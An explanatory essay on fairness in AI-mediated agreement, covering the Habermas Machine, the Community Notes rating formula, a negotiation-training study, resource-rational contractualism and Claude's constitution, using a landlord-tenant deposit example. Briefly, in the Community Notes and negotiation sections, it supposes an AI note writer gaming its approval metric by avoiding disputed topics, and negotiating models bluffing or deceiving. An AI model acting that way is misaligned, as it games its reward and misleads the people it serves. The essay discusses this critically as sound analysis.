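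A further problem with using approval as a reward is that ratings don't show whether people approve of a statement as a settlement or as a description of their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it records the discussion fairly, including what remains unsettled. A statement that "tenants think landlords should pay for fading, and landlords disagree" could win everyone's approval on those grounds, but it wouldn't settle what to do with the £600.

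The machine's statements were at least more informative than the human mediators', so in groups of five it wasn't winning approval by being vaguer. In much larger groups, it might have to be vaguer to win approval. A town could avoid this by splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages. But if a tenth of the residents held a minority view and were spread evenly, each table would have one of them. Their view could disappear from every table's statement before the first merge, even though 100 people held it.

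### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on the social network X, works with far larger numbers. Users write notes and other users rate how helpful they are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The core of the system is a formula that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

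predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the user's ratings tend to be. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single line of opinion, so their product is positive when the note suits the user's side and negative when it doesn't. The term iₙ is the note's general helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that favors explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible. In the basic version of the rule, a note needs an iₙ of about 0.4 to be classed as helpful.

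Suppose μ is 0.3, no user is unusually generous, and there are two camps, at +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates note A at 1 and everyone in the second rates it at 0. If we ignore the penalty, the values that fit are iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Both camps rate note B at 0.8, which gives iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. X would publish B but not A.

If nine of every ten raters belong to the first camp, note A has the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.8, but its iₙ is still 0.2. A camp therefore can't get its favourite notes published by outnumbering the other one. A note can still pass if one camp likes it much more than the other does. In this example, ratings of 1 from one camp and 0.4 from the other are enough.

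The formula protects people only from notes that favor one side of the division of opinion it has found. On X, that division is largely between left and right. If landlords and tenants were each split evenly between left and right, a note that was unfair to tenants could please most people on both sides, and the system would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI systems write notes, while people still rate them. The system's developers and several academics have proposed using the ratings to train the AI writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. An AI writer's success rate under this rule measures approval from both camps, so the writer could raise it by concentrating on fake photographs and scams, which neither camp defends, and avoiding the subjects on which the camps disagree. To find out whether the AI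 writer had become fairer, a researcher would have to compare its notes with people's notes on the same disputed posts.

### How the counting rule changes the winner

The outcome can depend heavily on how a system combines ratings. In an invented example, seven landlords and three tenants rate three draft rules on repainting from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Each landlord | Each tenant | Average of all ten | Lower group | Average of the two groups |
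|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants pay for repainting | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Landlords pay for fading, tenants for damage | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Both sides share the costs fairly | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |

Scoring drafts by average approval selects the one the majority favors, because seven delighted landlords outweigh three angry tenants. Scoring each draft by the approval of the less satisfied group selects the vague draft. Giving the two groups equal weight, roughly as Community Notes does with its two camps, selects the only draft that both specifies who pays for what and appeals to tenants.

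The Habermas Machine's election would also choose the first draft, since seven of the ten people prefer it to either alternative. The election prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it doesn't protect a minority from a majority that votes for its own interests. In the experiments, minorities probably received extra weight because the model wrote new drafts after reading their criticisms, and because some majority members were willing to rank considerate drafts highly. Most participants were discussing public policy and not their own money, so landlords voting on who pays for paint might be less generous.

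Protecting the least satisfied person has a drawback too, because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose one landlord rates the second and third drafts at 0. If the system goes by the lowest individual rating, the first draft now wins with a score of 1. Averaging within each group before comparing the groups makes this harder, since one landlord in seven can't lower his group's rating very far. Rankings also help, because people can't use them to exaggerate how much they dislike something, though they can still misreport the order.

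None of these rules detects vagueness. The third draft scores well because a landlord can take "fairly" to mean that the tenant pays half, while the tenant takes it to mean that she pays nothing. A trainer could ask each side what a draft would require in the £600 case, and reject drafts that get different answers. The ratings would then measure whether people accept the terms and not just the wording.

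### Two copies of one model negotiating

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (March 2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to take part in a disagreement, which neither the Habermas Machine nor Community Notes does. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality. Two copies of the model each took a persona from a pair and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had settled on something concrete. One copy then summarised the result.

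Negotiations that failed to reach agreement earned a reward of 0. For those that succeeded, the reward was GPT-4o-mini's score of the summary, from 0 to 5, for "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Training then made the dialogue that led to high-scoring summaries more likely.

The requirement to agree had less influence than the design suggests. The model already reached agreement about 91% of the time, and the algorithm compared negotiations in batches of eight. If failures were independent, about 47% of batches (0.91⁸) would have contained no failures, and what the model learned from those batches would have depended only on the Collective Agency score. By the end of training, the agreement rate was about 97%, which would raise the share of batches without a failure to 78%.

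The trained model got better at resolving conflicts, at least according to GPT-5.2, which compared its answers to 100 new dilemmas with the original model's. GPT-5.2 picked the trained model's answers in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where it reached a consistent verdict, depending on how the models generated text. A version trained on the same standard without negotiation won only 40% to 42% of its comparisons with the original. Negotiating therefore seems to have helped, though Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate its effect from that of training on dilemmas. The average number of rounds before agreement also fell, from about 2.3 to 1.9, but the researchers warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

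One of the paper's own examples suggests that this is a real concern. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona prioritises confidentiality and the other prioritises justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, and added that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", although the client can refuse. GPT-5.2 criticised the original model's answer for promising exoneration while leaving too much to the client, but preferred the trained model's answer, which has the same fault. The plan avoids choosing between confidentiality and justice only if the client cooperates. If the client refuses, keeping the confession secret leaves an innocent person in prison.

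The set-up also lacks the conflict of interest that makes agreement hard for people. Neither copy got a higher reward for securing a better deal for its own persona, because the reward depended on the joint summary. Each copy also had instructions to take the other's goal into account as well as its own. A copy playing either the landlord or the tenant could give up the £600 in the first round without reducing its reward. The training therefore resembles practice at writing proposals together more than at meeting the objections of someone with something to lose. Rewarding each copy for its own side's outcome would restore the conflict, but it would also bring back the incentive to bluff and deceive.

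### Simulating the agreement

Instead of hoping that a reward for agreement will select fair terms, developers can specify the standard directly. Levine and colleagues, who score an arrangement by multiplying the parties' gains, call their version resource-rational contractualism, because the effort a system spends on working out an agreement should depend on the case. A system can simulate a full negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted on a rule, or simply follow an established rule. It should choose the method *m* with the highest expected value of

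∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

The first term is that product for the arrangement xₘ that the method produces, and the second is the cost of using the method. Suppose a standard rule on deposits gives a product of 13 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation gives 16 at a cost of 5. The rule is better, by 12 to 11. If the gains were ten times as large for both parties, the products would be 1,300 and 1,600, and the negotiation would be worth simulating.

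This formula handles vagueness better than approval does because it scores what happens to people rather than what they think of a text. If "share the costs fairly" leaves the landlord free to keep everything, the tenant gains nothing and the product is zero.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by changing models' instructions, without any training. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. For example, an AI agent might have to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it can't reach. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect. Models told to choose a method first were also accurate, and used an amount of effort between the other two. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what would benefit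 everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for that, so the result shows that models can follow the method but doesn't show that its verdicts are fair.

Imagined consent is also easy to abuse. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) comment on a companion theory of how people make moral judgements. They point out that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, so they doubt that people can accurately simulate a fair agreement. A letting agency's model might similarly conclude that a reasonable tenant would surely consent to the deduction.

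### Bargaining power and impartiality

Even a perfect simulation might not be impartial in the sense that contractualists want, because the product measures each person's gain over what they would get without a deal. Suppose the tenant and landlord must divide the £600, and a formal dispute would leave her with the equivalent of £300 and him with £200, after the cost and trouble. The product is highest when they split the remaining £100 equally, so she gets £350. Now suppose she needs money by Friday, so a slow dispute is worth only £100 to her. That leaves £300 to split, and she gets £250. She gets £100 less because she is desperate, although the facts about the paint are the same.

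The formula would treat a desperate landlord the same way, so it passes the role-swap test if everything about the parties' positions swaps along with them. It is impartial between people but gives weight to their power. Mullen and Bauman object that a complete theory must consider whether the existing distribution of resources is just, as well as what people would accept given their alternatives. Ordinary moral judgments seem to support this objection in some cases. In Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, more than 80% of participants judged the bargaining solution to one scenario immoral, and a plurality said the same about another. These results show that people don't automatically consider a rational bargain fair, though two scenarios can't show how often they judge one immoral.

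This reflects a disagreement among theories that all appeal to agreement. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* contrasts David Gauthier, who emphasises individual rationality, with John Rawls, who emphasises impartiality, and Scanlon, who emphasises justifiability. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that Levine's theory of human judgement conflates Gauthier's kind of theory with the other two. They argue that when the parties are unequal, we can't explain moral judgements without principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

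Gabriel and Franklin, two of Levine's co-authors on the AI proposal, have since suggested a change in this direction. In their June 2026 comment, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, they propose a version centred on impartial deliberation, both for choosing the principles that AI should follow and for guiding its moral reasoning.

Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way to make deliberation impartial. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes people choosing principles without knowing which position they will occupy, so they must rely on general considerations. Someone who might be either party to the deposit dispute has good reason to reject a rule that lets the landlord profit from the tenant's urgent need for money. The method also produces principles, which the public can examine more easily than thousands of separate judgements about cases. But people behind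 the veil still have to decide how much weight to give the worst-off, and a utilitarian and a contractualist could answer differently.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic included a standard of this kind in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to shape its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to be a presence that people of many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. Where ethical traditions disagree, it wants Claude to favour cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of stakeholders could accept. It adds that this doesn't mean being bland or pleasing everyone, and mentions the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as useful aids.

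The phrase "reason to welcome" Claude is closer to Scanlon's view than to a system that counts approval. For example, a landlord may dislike being told that fading is ordinary wear and still have reason to welcome a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. The text also covers people outside the conversation, who have no say in the Habermas Machine or Community Notes.

But a written standard affects a model only through training, and a person or a model has to judge whether the answers meet it. Levine and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for doing this. A model criticises and revises its answers using the written principles, then learns from the revisions. An AI model then judges further answers against the principles, and its judgements are used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. If the AI judge assumes that most stakeholders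 think like landlords, training will favour landlords however the constitution is worded. Tenants could correct that mistake, which is a reason to combine a written standard with ratings from people on both sides.

The constitution also doesn't ask Claude to be neutral in every role. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. So it could write the landlord's letter in one conversation and the tenant's in another, as long as it deceived neither. The role-swap test applies when each of them asks Claude who is right.
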